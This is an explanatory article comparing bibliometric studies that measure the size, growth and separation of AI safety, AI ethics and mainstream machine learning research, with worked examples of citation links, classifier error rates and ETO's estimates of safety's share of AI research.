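# Measuring the AI safety, AI ethics and machine learning literatures: size, growth and separation

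## What a literature map measures, and which literatures are compared

Bibliometrics is the study of research through data about its publications, such as who wrote them, where they appeared and which earlier works they cite. Researchers use it to make literature maps. They start from a corpus, the set of papers under study, and place papers or authors near one another according to the links between them. Since about 2020, several groups of researchers have mapped work on the risks of artificial intelligence to find out how large that work is and whether the people who do it form one field or several. Their answers depend a good deal on which links they counted.

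### The three literatures

AI safety papers are about preventing unintended or dangerous behaviour in AI systems. A typical one is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and five colleagues circulated in 2016. It describes five problems for engineers, including reward hacking, where a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend, and scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising a system when checking everything it does would take too much time or money. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit the paper with turning philosophers' worries about superintelligence into a technical programme.

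AI ethics papers are about harms that AI does to people and groups, such as bias, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody is accountable for. In *Gender Shades* (2018), a standard example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph and found that the programs were wrong most often for women with darker skin.

Mainstream machine learning covers papers that mainly aim to build better learning systems. For example, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani and colleagues proposed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and reported its translation scores and the computation used in training. The paper has no section on harm or loss of control, and few readers in 2017 would have expected one.

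The main venues for mainstream machine learning are three large annual conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. AI ethics has two smaller conferences of its own, both dating from 2018. FAccT covers fairness, accountability and transparency, and AIES covers AI, ethics and society. In 2025, NeurIPS accepted 5,286 papers to its main track and FAccT accepted 206, according to Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026). Many safety and ethics papers appear at the large conferences, however, so a paper's venue does not reliably show which literature it belongs to.

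Safety has no comparable home. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, no peer-reviewed conference deals exclusively with it. One could quibble: Roytburg and Miller count SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, among the venues specific to ethics and safety, but it contributes only 130 papers to their data. The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference, with 58 items online, come from a meeting that covers safety and ethics together. Nor can a researcher simply download the safety papers from a preprint server, since, as ETO's *How we define AI safety* points out, the leading repositories have no single category for them. (ETO is the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University.)

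Much safety work circulates instead as preprints, laboratory reports and posts on the websites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, complained that this makes ideas harder to share and more likely to be reinvented. They also noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided, for security reasons, not to publish most of its work. The corpus in *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) included 372 full-length manuscripts that were not on the main preprint server, 582 wiki entries and 494 transcripts of lectures and interviews. A group is now setting up a peer-reviewed journal, announced in *An Alignment Journal*, for foundational work that existing outlets serve badly.

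Because of these habits, a map built only from conference papers should make AI safety look smaller than it is, and probably closer to mainstream machine learning. Forum posts seldom have the records that citation analysis needs (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left blog posts out for that reason), so an argument between two researchers there is missing from the map. The safety papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML are presumably the ones most like the rest of machine learning.

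### The claim under test

The claim that researchers in safety, ethics and core machine learning rarely cite one another or work together contains six separate claims, one about citation and one about collaboration for each of the three pairs of literatures. Roytburg and Miller check only collaboration between safety and ethics, and a firm result there would leave the other five claims open.

Safety and ethics researchers each have a complaint about the other. The ethics complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the Distraction Argument, is that talk of improbable future catastrophes draws money, talent and attention away from harms that people suffer now. Silva and Oduro illustrate it with an interview of Max Tegmark, cofounder of the Future of Life Institute. Asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once humanity is extinct "all these other issues cease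 to even matter". The complaint from the engineering side, the Scoping Argument, is that ethics proposals are hard to put into practice because a call for justice or inclusivity does not specify what to change in a model's design or training.

The strength of the first complaint depends on whether safety and ethics research compete for the same resources. Häggström (2026), in *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, observes that the perceived conflict centres on competition for a fixed pool of attention and resources, and argues that this perception rests mostly on misunderstandings. If, for instance, safety research is funded by money that would never have gone to fairness audits, the charge that it diverts funding is much weaker. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the two arguments underlie the separation they measured, but they do not test this. Their data record co-authorship,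 and separate departments, funders and conferences could produce the same pattern among researchers who had no disagreement.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when two communities coexist without engaging, one may rediscover a concept the other already has, without citing it. A map ought to be able to detect this effect of the split, which would appear as papers with similar content and no citation between them. Detecting it requires measuring both content and citations.

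### Five kinds of link

A *direct citation* runs from a paper to an earlier work in its reference list, and it is a cross-citation if the two belong to different literatures. *Co-citation* links two papers when a third paper cites both. *Bibliographic coupling* links two papers when both cite the same work. *Co-authorship* links people who have written a paper together, or papers that share an author.

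*Textual similarity* needs neither references nor names. A language model converts each title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and the researcher compares the lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity. For embeddings u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u · v multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the products, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. The value is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

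All three citation measures can be computed from one matrix, M, which has a row and a column for every paper, with a 1 where the row's paper cites the column's paper and a 0 everywhere else. M itself records direct citations. The entry for papers i and j in M Mᵀ is the number of references they share (coupling), and the same entry in Mᵀ M is the number of papers that cite them both (co-citation).

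Suppose the corpus consists of six invented papers:

- A (mainstream, 2017, by Adams) introduces a way to train a model on human ratings.
- B (safety, 2021, by Baker and Costa) shows that models trained this way learn to flatter their raters. It cites A.
- C (ethics, 2021, by Diallo) shows that raters mark down a minority dialect and that the model picks up the habit. It cites A.
- D (safety, 2022, by Evans) traces which internal parts of a model produced a given answer. It cites C, in one sentence of its introduction.
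- E (ethics, 2024, by Costa and Diallo) works out how to tell rejected loan applicants which parts of a model's calculation decided their case. It cites none of the others.
- F (mainstream, 2024, by Fischer) surveys training on human ratings. It cites A, B and C.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers with no meaning we can name. This example uses two, the first for how much a paper concerns human ratings and the second for how much it concerns explaining a model's decisions. B is (1, 0), C is (3, 1), D is (0, 1) and E is (1, 3). For B and C, the products add up to 1 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 3, the lengths are 1 and √10, and the cosine is 3/√10, or about 0.95. The corpus's four pairs of one safety paper and one ethics paper compare as follows.

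| Pair | Direct citations | Shared references | Papers citing both | Shared authors | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| B and E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.32 |
| D and C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| D and E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

D and E are about nearly the same thing, and E came out two years after D, but no reference or shared author connects them. This is the kind of rediscovery Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have in mind. B and E share an author, Costa, but have little else in common. Four researchers, each using a different one of the first four measures, could all report that one in four safety–ethics pairs is connected, but their results would refer to three different pairs.

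The mainstream papers are well connected to both of the other literatures by citation, since B and C cite A, and F cites B and C. They have no co-authorship links to either, because neither Adams nor Fischer has written with anyone else in the corpus. Among the other authors, Baker is two steps from Diallo, and the only path between them runs through Costa.

The measures are therefore evidence of different relationships between papers. Direct citation is evidence of influence, but weak evidence for any single pair, because a passing mention like D's, or a hostile one, counts as much as a citation to work the paper builds on. Bibliographic coupling shows that two papers draw on some of the same earlier work. Co-citation shows that later writers treat two papers as belonging together, and it takes time to build up. B and C have been coupled since 2021, but no paper cited both until F appeared.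 In a literature as young as AI safety, that delay can make papers look isolated merely because they are recent. Co-authorship is evidence of social contact, and textual similarity is evidence of a shared subject.

Specialists in mapping have argued over which link works best. Boyack and Klavans (2010), in *Co‐citation analysis, bibliographic coupling, and direct citation*, note that earlier comparisons had given varying results, and they ran their own on 2,153,769 biomedical articles. They tested which link sorts papers into the most accurate clusters, but that link may not be the right one for detecting whether two communities interact. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because they regard citations as noisy and an imperfect sign of how readers received a work. They concede that co-authorship misses influence between researchers who don't write together. Their choice suits the "work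 together" half of the claim but can't test the "cite" half.

Researchers also need a baseline to compare a count with. To judge whether one connected pair in four is few or many, they need to know how many pairs would be connected by chance, which they estimate with a null model, a randomised version of the same data.

### The studies since 2020

The first studies measured size. In 2020 Juric and colleagues searched three publication databases with a query for each subfield and counted the papers by year. They classified ethics as part of safety, so their design could not reveal a gap between the two. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map of all science from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where they worked. The map consists of citation clusters, which are groups of papers linked more densely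 by citations to one another than to other papers, and Toner and Acharya looked for the clusters where safety work was concentrated. ETO, which is part of CSET, then trained a machine learning model to identify safety articles in a very large database. It published the resulting estimates in 2024, in *The state of global AI safety research*, and updated them a year later in *Still a drop in the bucket*.

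Roytburg and Miller made separation the main subject in December 2025. They present their co-authorship networks as the first large-scale quantitative evidence of the divide. In March 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the wording and topics of 3,550 safety and ethics papers. Silva and Oduro, also in 2026, used language models to sort 69,290 conference abstracts to see which harms each literature describes and how often each deals with race. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), a forum post, sorted ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers in a similar way and named citation networks as possible future work. None of these four studies measures how often one literature cites another.

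## Choosing the papers and deciding which count as safety or ethics

To count safety papers and measure their separation from ethics papers, researchers first need a list of each. Four of the groups introduced above describe their selection in enough detail to follow, and their lists differ to a surprising extent. ETO starts from a huge database. Roytburg and Miller start from conference proceedings, as do Silva and Oduro. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh start from two ethics conferences and a list of organisations known for safety work.

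### Four ways of building a corpus

ETO first defined AI safety as research that focuses on making AI systems do what their makers intend, with few harmful side effects, under real-world conditions. The definition is deliberately broad and covers robustness, explainability, alignment with human intentions, undesired bias and the testing of deployed systems. It leaves out purely normative arguments about what fairness is, most privacy-preserving machine learning, and indirect effects, such as the chance that AI might eventually destabilise some kinds of government. It also leaves out research agendas, a rule that would exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* if applied literally.

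ETO's *Documentation* for the Merged Academic Corpus, its database of over 280 million scholarly articles, describes how ETO then applied the definition. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety or not. ETO then wrote 83 labelling functions, which are simple rules for guessing an article's label. Of these, 69 use a word, a text pattern, a venue or a range of years, and 14 use the group of similar texts that an article falls into. ETO kept only rules with at least 74% precision, meaning that at least 74% of their guesses were right. It used the rules together to give provisional labels to the annotated articles and 15,000 others, trained a classifier on those labels, and ran it on the English-language AI articles in the database.

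A separate classifier first decides whether an article is about AI, so each article has to pass two models. CSET's *Identifying AI Research* compared four methods for this first step, including keyword search, and found that a model trained on arXiv's subject labels did much better than the other three.

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers, including archived workshop papers, from the proceedings of 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of each field, and two graduate researchers reviewed the lists. If a paper matched at least one keyword, they used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to check whether its main topic was safety or ethics. They report that 11,831 papers passed the keyword filter and 6,442 of those also passed the Gemini filter.

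Roytburg and Miller used the language model's classification only to decide whether to include a paper. To label each included paper, they divided its number of safety keyword matches by its total number of keyword matches. A paper with a score of 1 is labelled pure safety, one with a score of 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. So a paper could be included because the model classified it as ethics, then be labelled safety because the only keyword in its abstract was "explainability". They don't report how often this happened.

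Silva and Oduro used language models for all of the classification. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an openly available model, sorted 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences by title and abstract into ethics, safety, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. When unsure, the model had to choose ethics or safety, so that doubtful papers would reach the second stage. In that stage, which Silva and Oduro call the motivation gate, a model used a longer prompt to score how central safety or ethics was to each paper. A paper scored 1 if safety or ethics was a side note, 2 if it was one of several equal goals and 3 if it was the main goal. Silva and Oduro excluded papers that scored 1. Of the 8,374 papers that reached the gate, 6,408 passed. The second stage cannot restore a paper dropped in the first or move one from ethics to safety. The model may note that another class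 fits better, but Silva and Oduro keep the original class.

Their definition of safety is much narrower than ETO's. It covers aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. They took it from the safety frameworks of leading AI companies because, they say, those frameworks determine which risks the companies act on.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used no classifier. They counted every paper published at FAccT (937) or AIES (833) since 2018 as an ethics paper, whatever its topic, for a total of 1,770. Of the 1,780 safety papers, they picked 1,397 by hand from the output of 35 organisations and of individual researchers whom an earlier survey had identified. The organisations range from Redwood Research, a small safety nonprofit, to OpenAI, Meta and RAND. The other 383 safety papers came from a review Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh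 had already done.

For its review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed work. A paper had to contain a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for some stage in a system's life. The last condition can't have removed many papers, since "model", "data" and "system" all satisfy it. The search found 2,666 papers, and following references from 11 influential papers added 117. The review then excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or had results that applied to only one narrow domain.

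### Four borderline papers

Robustness, bias, explanation and privacy are where the four procedures come apart. Take four invented papers, one on each:

- The robustness paper is about adversarial examples. It shows that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong answer.
- The bias paper measures how strongly a language model associates nursing with women and engineering with men.
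- The explanation paper introduces a way to highlight the parts of an image that led a trained classifier to its answer.
- The privacy paper improves differential privacy, a technique that adds noise during training so that the finished model reveals very little about any one person's data.

| Paper | ETO | Roytburg and Miller | Silva and Oduro | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples for image classifiers | Safety | Safety, if a keyword matches | Neither (reliability) | Safety, if their search or a listed source supplied it |
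| Social bias in a language model | Safety | Ethics | Ethics | Ethics if at FAccT or AIES, otherwise probably absent |
| Explanation method for a classifier | Safety | Safety, or mixed if it also matches an ethics keyword | Neither (reliability) | Safety or ethics, depending on the source |
| Differential privacy | Usually outside | Ethics, if a keyword matches | Ethics | Safety or ethics, depending on the source |

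None of the four papers is classified the same way everywhere. ETO has no ethics category, so the bias paper is either counted as safety or left out. A researcher who compared ETO's safety total with another source's ethics total would count many fairness papers twice.

Whether Roytburg and Miller count a paper as safety or ethics depends heavily on the wording of its abstract. The keyword lists printed in their appendix contain only about 80 terms each, fewer than the stated totals. The printed safety list has "AI robustness" and "adversarial testing" but not "adversarial examples", and the ethics list has "data privacy" but not "differential privacy". The safety keywords also include "testing" and "validation", which authors use in every branch of machine learning.

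Silva and Oduro have the most detailed rules, but some of them divide papers that belong together. They class attacks that extract training data from a large language model as safety, but privacy-preserving training, which defends against those attacks, as ethics. If the defence paper cites the attack, a citation study would record contact between ethics and safety. This is not a rare case, since privacy makes up almost half of their ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML. They also divide work on explanation. Papers that give general insight into how models represent things count as safety, papers that explain decisions to the people affected count as ethics, and methods for explaining a narrow model after the fact count as reliability.

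Silva and Oduro also class social bias in language models as ethics, unless a paper treats it mainly as a frontier-safety problem, for instance by trying to provoke harmful output. They concede that under this rule, research on race falls under ethics partly by definition. They therefore test their claims about race with measures that do not use the class label, such as the words an abstract uses to describe the harm.

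Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify each paper by its source, such as the conference or laboratory it came from. Both of their corpora contain work on differential privacy and explanation methods. Classifying by source is useful for measuring how far the subjects of two communities overlap, because no definition has separated the subjects beforehand. It is less useful for counting papers, since the same privacy paper would count as ethics at FAccT, might count as safety if it came from a listed laboratory, and would be missing if a university group published it at ICML.

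The choice also affects how separate the literatures look. Work on adversarial examples for image classifiers shares a lot with ordinary machine learning, so a study that counts it as safety should find safety closer to the mainstream than a study that doesn't. Silva and Oduro handle this by putting reliability in a separate category, so readers who prefer a broader definition can count it as safety.

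### How far to trust the labels

ETO had other researchers at CSET label 256 of its articles a second time, using the same written definition. The two sets of labels agreed on 75% of the articles, and a classifier trained on such labels could not be expected to do much better.

On annotated data held back for checking, ETO's classifier found 79.8% of the real safety articles (its recall), and 73.1% of the articles it flagged were real safety articles (its precision). At those rates it would flag about 109 articles for every 100 real ones, so the missed articles and the wrongly flagged ones nearly cancel in a total.

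These errors may not cancel out in the full database, though. ETO reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 76.3% for safety articles and an average of 82.5% over both classes. These figures imply that about 31% of the articles used for checking were safety articles, and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the rest. Safety's share of AI research as a whole is far smaller. If it were 5%, the same error rates would give 4 correct flags and 12 wrong ones per 100 AI articles, a precision of about 24%. The true precision is surely higher, because ETO drew some of its annotated articles from safety-related workshops and conferences, whose non-safety articles are harder to tell from safety articles than random AI articles are. Still, the 73.1% precision comes from a sample with an unusually high share of safety articles. ETO warns that the model sometimes produces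 false positives and that its totals are estimates.

Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, 75 each on safety, on ethics and on neither. The keywords matched 90.67% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers. Both rates are probably overestimates, because the safety and ethics papers came from the same surveys as the keywords. The reported false positive rates are 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics, which Roytburg and Miller cite as their reason for adding the language model.

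Those false positive rates can't describe the filter actually used, which passed 11,831 of the 102,329 papers, or 11.6%. A paper passed if it matched either list, so at those rates at least 56% of unrelated papers would have passed. Since most of the papers are unrelated to either field, that would be something like 50,000 papers. The unrelated test papers came from NeurIPS, where 12.8% of papers passed, including some that really were about safety or ethics. At that rate, a random 75 NeurIPS papers would produce about ten matches, compared with 42 at a rate of 56%.

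One possible explanation is that the test used a looser version of the search than the one used to build the corpus. A less likely one is that the false positives include safety papers that matched an ethics keyword and ethics papers that matched a safety keyword. In that case, 84 of the 150 papers outside ethics matched the ethics list. If those 84 included all 75 safety papers, only 9 of the 75 unrelated papers matched, or 12%, which fits the corpus well. But every safety paper in the test would then have had to match an ethics keyword, while only 9.5% of the papers in the final corpus match both lists.

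The test does not measure the error rates of the real filter. The real filter appears stricter, because a paper had to match a keyword before it reached the language model, so it probably lets in fewer irrelevant papers but misses more relevant ones.

The filter also behaved strangely from one conference to the next. It passed 5.8% of papers at ICLR and 5.6% at ICML, less than half the rate at NeurIPS, although the three publish similar work. The language model then kept 98% of the ICLR matches and only 53% of the NeurIPS ones. Something other than subject matter seems to be at work, and comparisons between these conferences within the corpus need care. (The rows for the individual venues also add up to 11,746, which is 85 short of the stated total.)

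For the language-model filter, two people judged 120 of its decisions, and Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between them. Cohen's kappa is agreement corrected for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of papers on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each used every label as often as before but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Roytburg and Miller say the raters agreed on 111 examples, and 111 divided by 120 is 0.925, so the figure they report as kappa looks like pₒ instead. If both raters said yes half the time, the real kappa would be 0.85. That is still high, and the two raters also agreed with the language model on 109 and 113 of the 120 decisions.

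Silva and Oduro checked their labels by giving the same prompts to a second model, Gemma 4. The two models agreed on whether to keep or drop 98% of papers in the first-stage screen (kappa 0.89). They agreed on 85% at the motivation gate (kappa 0.46). Silva and Oduro point out that kappa falls when one label dominates, and that 77% of screened papers pass the gate.

If two raters agree on 85% of papers and each passes half of them, chance agreement (pₑ) is 0.5 and kappa is 0.70. If they still agree on 85% but one passes 77% of papers and the other 91%, pₑ rises to 0.77 × 0.91 + 0.23 × 0.09, or about 0.72, and kappa drops to 0.46. Another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, uses an estimate of chance agreement that stays stable when most papers get the same label, and it is 0.79 for the gate.

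Lopsided labels only partly explain the lower kappa at the gate, however. Labels are even more lopsided in the screen, where about 88% of papers are dropped and chance agreement is about 78%, yet kappa there is 0.89. The models disagree much more often at the gate. It is harder to decide whether fairness is a side note in a paper or one of its goals than whether the paper is about fairness at all.

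The 91% in the example is the pass rate for Gemma that reproduces both of Silva and Oduro's coefficients, though they do not report it themselves. At that rate, the study would have confirmed about 7,600 papers with Gemma at the gate, instead of 6,408. One author reviewed 34 disagreements between the models at the gate and agreed with the original, stricter model in 29. On the screen, the same author agreed with Gemma in 18 of 30 cases, and all 18 were papers that the original model should have dropped. The design favours keeping doubtful papers at that stage, so this is the preferable kind of error.

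These checks are better than most in the area, but they establish less than the coefficients might suggest, because two models that follow the same instructions can make the same mistake and the human reviewer saw only the papers on which they differed. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* provides every paper online with the classifier's reasoning, which helps because outsiders can inspect individual decisions.

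### When two studies label the same papers

In an appendix, Silva and Oduro report a more demanding test. They matched 4,317 papers from Roytburg and Miller's corpus with papers in their own and compared the labels. The rows below give Roytburg and Miller's categories, and the percentages show how Silva and Oduro's screen classified the same papers.

| Roytburg and Miller's category | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
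|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two studies largely agree about which papers count as ethics, but they hardly agree about safety. Just over a quarter of the papers that one counts as safety also count as safety in the other. Silva and Oduro conclude that the scope of safety is a matter of definition. That seems right for the 31.0% in the reliability column, because Roytburg and Miller count robustness and uncertainty as safety and Silva and Oduro don't.

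The 32.1% in the last column is harder to explain by differences in definition. These are about 600 papers that Silva and Oduro's model classified as ordinary machine learning. They say the papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, and give the example of "conservative" reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from cautious estimates of its future reward. If so, nearly a third of the matched safety papers were included by mistake. This would affect Roytburg and Miller's main result. People who do ordinary machine learning have no particular reason to write with ethics researchers, so counting them as safety researchers would make safety and ethics look further apart. But Roytburg and Miller's annotators agreed with their filter on more than 90% of the decisions they checked, so Silva and Oduro's model may have misclassified some of the 600 papers. Having people read a hundred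 of them would do much to settle which classification is right.

Agreement also depends on the venue. Silva and Oduro's screen classed 96.6% of the matched FAccT papers and 95.3% of those from AIES as ethics or safety, but only 37.3% of those from NeurIPS. The labels are dependable at conferences whose names already identify their papers as ethics or safety work. The two methods mostly disagree at the large conferences, where these papers have to be separated from mainstream machine learning.

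The comparison starts from papers that Roytburg and Miller had kept, so it cannot measure how many relevant papers their keywords missed.

### What the corpora leave out

All four corpora omit forum writing, so every safety total is too low. If forum authors mostly respond to one another, this omission also makes safety look less self-contained than it is.

Laboratory reports are covered a little better. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected papers from company and nonprofit websites, and ETO includes a report if one of its sources lists it. The conference-based studies miss any report that never became a conference paper. Silva and Oduro found that only 28 of their 2,182 safety papers dealt with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, and they note how little peer-reviewed safety research addresses catastrophic risk. But when describing such work, they cite *Evaluating Frontier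 Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, by Mary Phuong and colleagues, as a preprint, a type of publication that their corpus excludes. Their count covers only the main tracks of ten conferences, so it is bound to be too low as an estimate of how much of this research exists.

Roytburg and Miller also exclude preprints, because preprints have not been peer reviewed, many later become conference papers and would be counted twice, and a search for them has no natural boundary. These reasons are decent, but safety relies so much on preprints that the exclusion probably shrinks the safety literature more than the ethics literature. Their corpus also ends before the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, so it misses much of the latest growth.

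ETO includes preprints and merges duplicates by comparing titles, abstracts, references and other details. When an article has several venues on record, ETO keeps the one whose name comes last in dictionary order. A paper that appeared both at a conference and on a preprint server may therefore be listed under either one, which can mislead anyone selecting papers by venue. The full database is closed to outsiders for licensing reasons, but researchers can get ETO's safety labels for papers in OpenAlex, a free database. ETO applies the same classifier there, according to its *Documentation* for that dataset.

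ETO's Research Almanac, the tool that publishes its safety figures, leaves out most work in languages other than English. Its *Documentation* says that the Almanac covers only articles with an English title or abstract, and that the underlying database holds relatively little Chinese-language research. These gaps lower the count of safety articles and understate China's contribution in particular. They could raise or lower safety's share of AI research, because many of the missing Chinese articles are not about safety. The Almanac also omits unpublished research, such as military work and much of what companies do internally. About half of the articles in the database, across all disciplines, have no abstract on record, so a classifier has little more than a title to work with and will presumably miss some safety papers.

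Gaps in the coverage of ethics papers get less attention. Much AI ethics work is published in philosophy, law and social science journals, which none of the three studies with an ethics corpus covers. Their ethics papers come from computing conferences, so they are probably more technical than the field as a whole. These gaps make ethics look smaller, and closer to safety and machine learning, than it is.

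Another gap in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sample has the opposite effect. They took their ethics papers only from the specialist conferences FAccT and AIES, so they missed ethics work at mainstream conferences, where about two-thirds of Silva and Oduro's ethics papers appeared. A fairness algorithm presented at NeurIPS is likely to resemble a safety paper more closely than a FAccT paper on public participation does, so leaving out such work probably makes the two literatures' topics look further apart than they are.

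## Estimating how much of all AI research concerns safety

The most quoted estimate of AI safety's share of all AI research is ETO's figure of about 2%, which it gave in 2024 and repeated in 2025. ETO's newest data imply a share of about 3%.

### From 2% to 3%

The estimate is the share of AI research articles in the merged database that the safety classifier also tags. ETO builds the database from five sources: OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, The Lens, Papers with Code and the preprint server arXiv. ETO's models tag which articles are AI research, which includes computer vision, language processing and robotics. Each edition covers six years.

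In its 2024 post, the Emerging Technology Observatory counted about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022 and called this 2% of AI research. Its companion post, *The state of global AI research*, gives a total of about 1.2 million AI articles, which makes the share 2.5%. The total may be nearer 1.25 million, since the same post lists 400,000 computer vision articles as 32% of it, and the share would then be 2.4%. The published 2% is therefore rounded down by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points.

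For 2018 to 2023, ETO counted about 45,000 safety articles and again put their share of AI research at about 2%. That share requires an AI total of more than 1.8 million articles, 50% larger than the total for a window one year earlier. A total that large is possible because ETO keeps adding older articles as its sources supply them, but the true share was probably higher than 2%.

In 2026 ETO moved the window to 2019 to 2024, as the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* explains. The total for safety follows from the Almanac's country figures. The Emerging Technology Observatory lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author and gives the United States a 21% share, so

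11,829 / 0.21 ≈ 56,300.

The 21% is rounded from a figure between 20.5% and 21.5%, so the total could be anywhere from 55,000 to 57,700. One check is the Almanac's list of top-cited articles, which contains the most cited tenth of each year's articles. It includes 1,643 American articles (30%) and 916 Chinese ones (16%). These counts round to those percentages only if the list has about 5,560 articles, which implies a total of about 55,600.

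The same method works for the denominator. On its page for AI as a whole, the Emerging Technology Observatory credits China with 459,932 articles and a 25% share, which gives 1.84 million. The American figures, 261,681 articles and 14%, give 1.87 million. Allowing for rounding in both, the total lies between 1.80 and 1.88 million. Safety's share is then

56,000 / 1,840,000 ≈ 3.0%,

and the extremes of the two ranges give 2.9% and 3.2%. For comparison, ETO counts more than 130,000 articles on large language models in the same six years, over twice as many as on safety.

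That margin covers only rounding, and the safety classifier's mistakes could matter far more. In ETO's check, the classifier wrongly flagged 13% of the articles that weren't about safety. The rate must be lower across the database, where it flags only 3% of all AI articles, but even a 1% rate would produce some 18,000 false entries, nearly a third of the total. Reading a random sample of a few hundred flagged articles would show how serious the problem is.

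### How the share could look steady while safety research quadrupled

Growth of 312% means that 2023 had 4.12 times as many safety articles as 2018. ETO explains the unchanged 2% by noting that AI research as a whole is growing too. This is only part of an explanation, since a share stays the same only when both counts grow at the same rate, and these did not. From 2017 to 2022 safety articles grew by 315% and AI articles by 121%. Safety's share therefore changed by a factor of

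4.15 / 2.21 ≈ 1.88.

Safety's share of AI research nearly doubled within the six years covered by ETO's 2% estimate. The estimate doesn't show this change because it is an average, and rounding it to a whole number obscures the change further.

If the yearly counts of AI articles and safety articles each grew at a constant rate and add up to ETO's totals, then AI articles rose from roughly 130,000 in 2017 to 287,000 in 2022 and safety articles from roughly 2,200 to 9,100. Safety's share therefore rose from about 1.7% to 3.2%. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) gives lower yearly counts of safety articles, around 1,800 in 2017 and over 7,000 in 2022, which put the share at 1.4% and about 2.5%.

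ETO's growth rates compare only the first and last year of a period, and the last two years of its data may be significantly incomplete because its sources lag. Missing articles should distort the growth rates more than safety's share of AI research, because they reduce both the safety count and the total. Researchers can calculate the share for each year from ETO's labels for OpenAlex.

Growth began before ETO's earliest window. Juric and colleagues, who collected their data in January 2020, covered 1985 to 2019 and found a significant increase from 2015. They adjusted their queries in Scopus, one of their three databases, until about 90% of a sample of results was relevant. Ethics papers had grown steadily since 2003, while AI policy had almost no literature until 2018. Interpretability, the study of how to make a model's workings understandable, was the largest contributor.

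Many of the papers that query brought in probably had little to do with safety as a purpose. The most frequent journal for technical safety was *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249 papers, whereas *AI and Society*, one of the two leading ethics journals, had 32. The keyword "decision trees" appeared 1,017 times and "fuzzy systems" 929 times. Both are older techniques that their users have long advertised as easy to interpret. Juric and colleagues did not count AI research as a whole, so their survey can support a claim about safety research's growth but not about its share of AI research.

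### Who writes the articles

An article counts once for each country that appears among its authors' organisations, so a paper by two researchers at American organisations and one at a Japanese organisation adds one to each country's total. The table covers the nine countries that are in the Almanac's top ten for both safety and AI as a whole, from 2019 to 2024. The last column is the first column divided by the country's number of AI articles.

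| Country | Safety articles | Growth in safety articles | Growth in AI articles | Safety as a share of the country's AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 35% | 4.5% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 119% | 1.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 43% | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 48% | 3.2% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 212% | 1.2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 43% | 3.4% |
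| France | 1,159 | 109% | 11% | 2.9% |
| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 70% | 2.5% |
| Japan | 931 | 130% | 14% | 1.6% |

Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in all nine countries. India's growth of 1,481% is so high because it started with few safety articles. Assuming a constant yearly growth rate, India would have gone from about 65 safety articles in 2019 to about 1,000 in 2024, and the United States from about 1,500 to 2,500. Each would have added roughly 1,000 articles, and China about 1,700.

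China publishes far more AI research than the United States but a good deal less safety research. The contrast is sharper among top-cited articles. China now accounts for 33% of top-cited AI articles and the United States for 24%, but their shares of top-cited safety articles are 16% and 30%. None of these figures include Chinese-language articles.

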